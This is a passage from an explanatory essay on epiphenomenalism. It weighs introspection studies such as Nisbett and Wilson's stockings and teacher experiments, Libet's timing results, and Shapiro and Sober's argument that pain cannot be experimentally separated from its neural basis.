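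The participants' mistake was understandable, because both people had their fingers on the board and it was hard to tell which of them had stopped it. People may judge more reliably when they act alone. Still, the result supports Jackson's claim that it can never be simply obvious that a feeling or thought caused a movement, though it does not show that thoughts never cause movements. A driver whose pedals are disconnected may briefly believe that he is braking when an instructor stops the car, but he does brake when he presses the pedal in his own car.

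Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people also make mistakes about their reasons. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None of the shoppers mentioned position when asked why, and almost all denied that it could have had any effect when the experimenters suggested it.

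In another study, students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same teacher, who had a strong Belgian accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his accent and appearance appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students did not realise that how much they liked him had affected these judgements. Some who saw the cold version thought instead that they disliked him because of his accent.

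These studies suggest that not everyone's account of their own motives can be trusted. But the shoppers were looking hard for differences between identical stockings, which made an irrelevant influence unusually likely to decide their choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that unconscious influences on some behaviour do not show that people usually fail to act on their beliefs and preferences. Someone who goes into a shop because their tights have a hole in them probably knows why they went in. And in the film study, the hidden influence was itself a mental state, the students' liking for the teacher, so the result does not support the view that mental states do nothing.

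### Holding the brain still

The clock and scanner experiments are about when a decision becomes conscious. Physicalism and epiphenomenalism are both compatible with this happening either as the brain makes the decision or several seconds after the decision begins. If every decision begins unconsciously, seconds before the person knows about it, a physicalist could still say that becoming conscious of it is a later brain event with effects of its own. If people become conscious of their decisions at the moment the brain makes them, an epiphenomenalist could still say that the brain event produces both the conscious decision and the movement, and that the conscious decision does nothing.

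The experiments also do not test whether felt quality makes a difference. Libet measured when an urge occurred, but his results would be the same whether the urge moved the finger because of how it felt or only because of which neurons were firing. According to the encyclopedia, these studies are not even meant to show that conscious states have no influence on what people say about them. They therefore do not bear on Mary's case, since her response to seeing red includes saying that she has learned something.

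A real test would have to remove the pain of a burn while leaving the brain activity unchanged, as the experimenter in Shapiro and Sober's example removes the parent mice's tails while leaving their genes alone. A painkiller does not do this, because it removes pain by changing what nerves or brain cells do. Flashing a word on a screen too briefly for anyone to see it does not isolate consciousness either. People often respond differently to words they see and words they do not, but their brains also respond differently. Huxley's operations on frogs had the same drawback.

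Better equipment would not let experimenters remove a pain while keeping the brain event that accompanies it. If the pain is identical with the brain event, the idea makes no sense, just as it makes no sense to drain the water from a glass and leave the H2O. If a bridging law connects the two, the idea makes sense, but experimenters cannot suspend a law of nature. Dualists can therefore ask what would have happened without the pain, but no experiment can settle their disagreements about the answer.

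Shapiro and Sober concluded that it is unreasonable to demand that pain contribute something beyond what its neural basis contributes. Baltimore (2010), in *Defending the Piggyback Principle against Shapiro and Sober's Empirical Approach*, objects that some reasons to deny that mental events have effects do not depend on testing for such a contribution. Michael Baumgartner also objected that Shapiro and Sober explain causation by what happens when someone intervenes on a thing. If nobody can intervene on pain separately from its neural basis, it is unclear that their account allows them to say that its painfulness causes anything. These objections seem right insofar as the impossibility of the test removes an argument against pain having effects but does not show that it has any.

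If researchers traced a decision through the brain and found neurons that regularly fired without enough physical cause, just when the person felt pain or made up their mind, that would count against epiphenomenalism. It would give them good reason to doubt causal closure and to look for an influence of the mind. Finding a complete physical cause every time would make interactionism much less plausible, but it would not decide between the physicalist, who says that the pain is among those physical causes, and the epiphenomenalist, who says that those causes produce both the pain and the movement.
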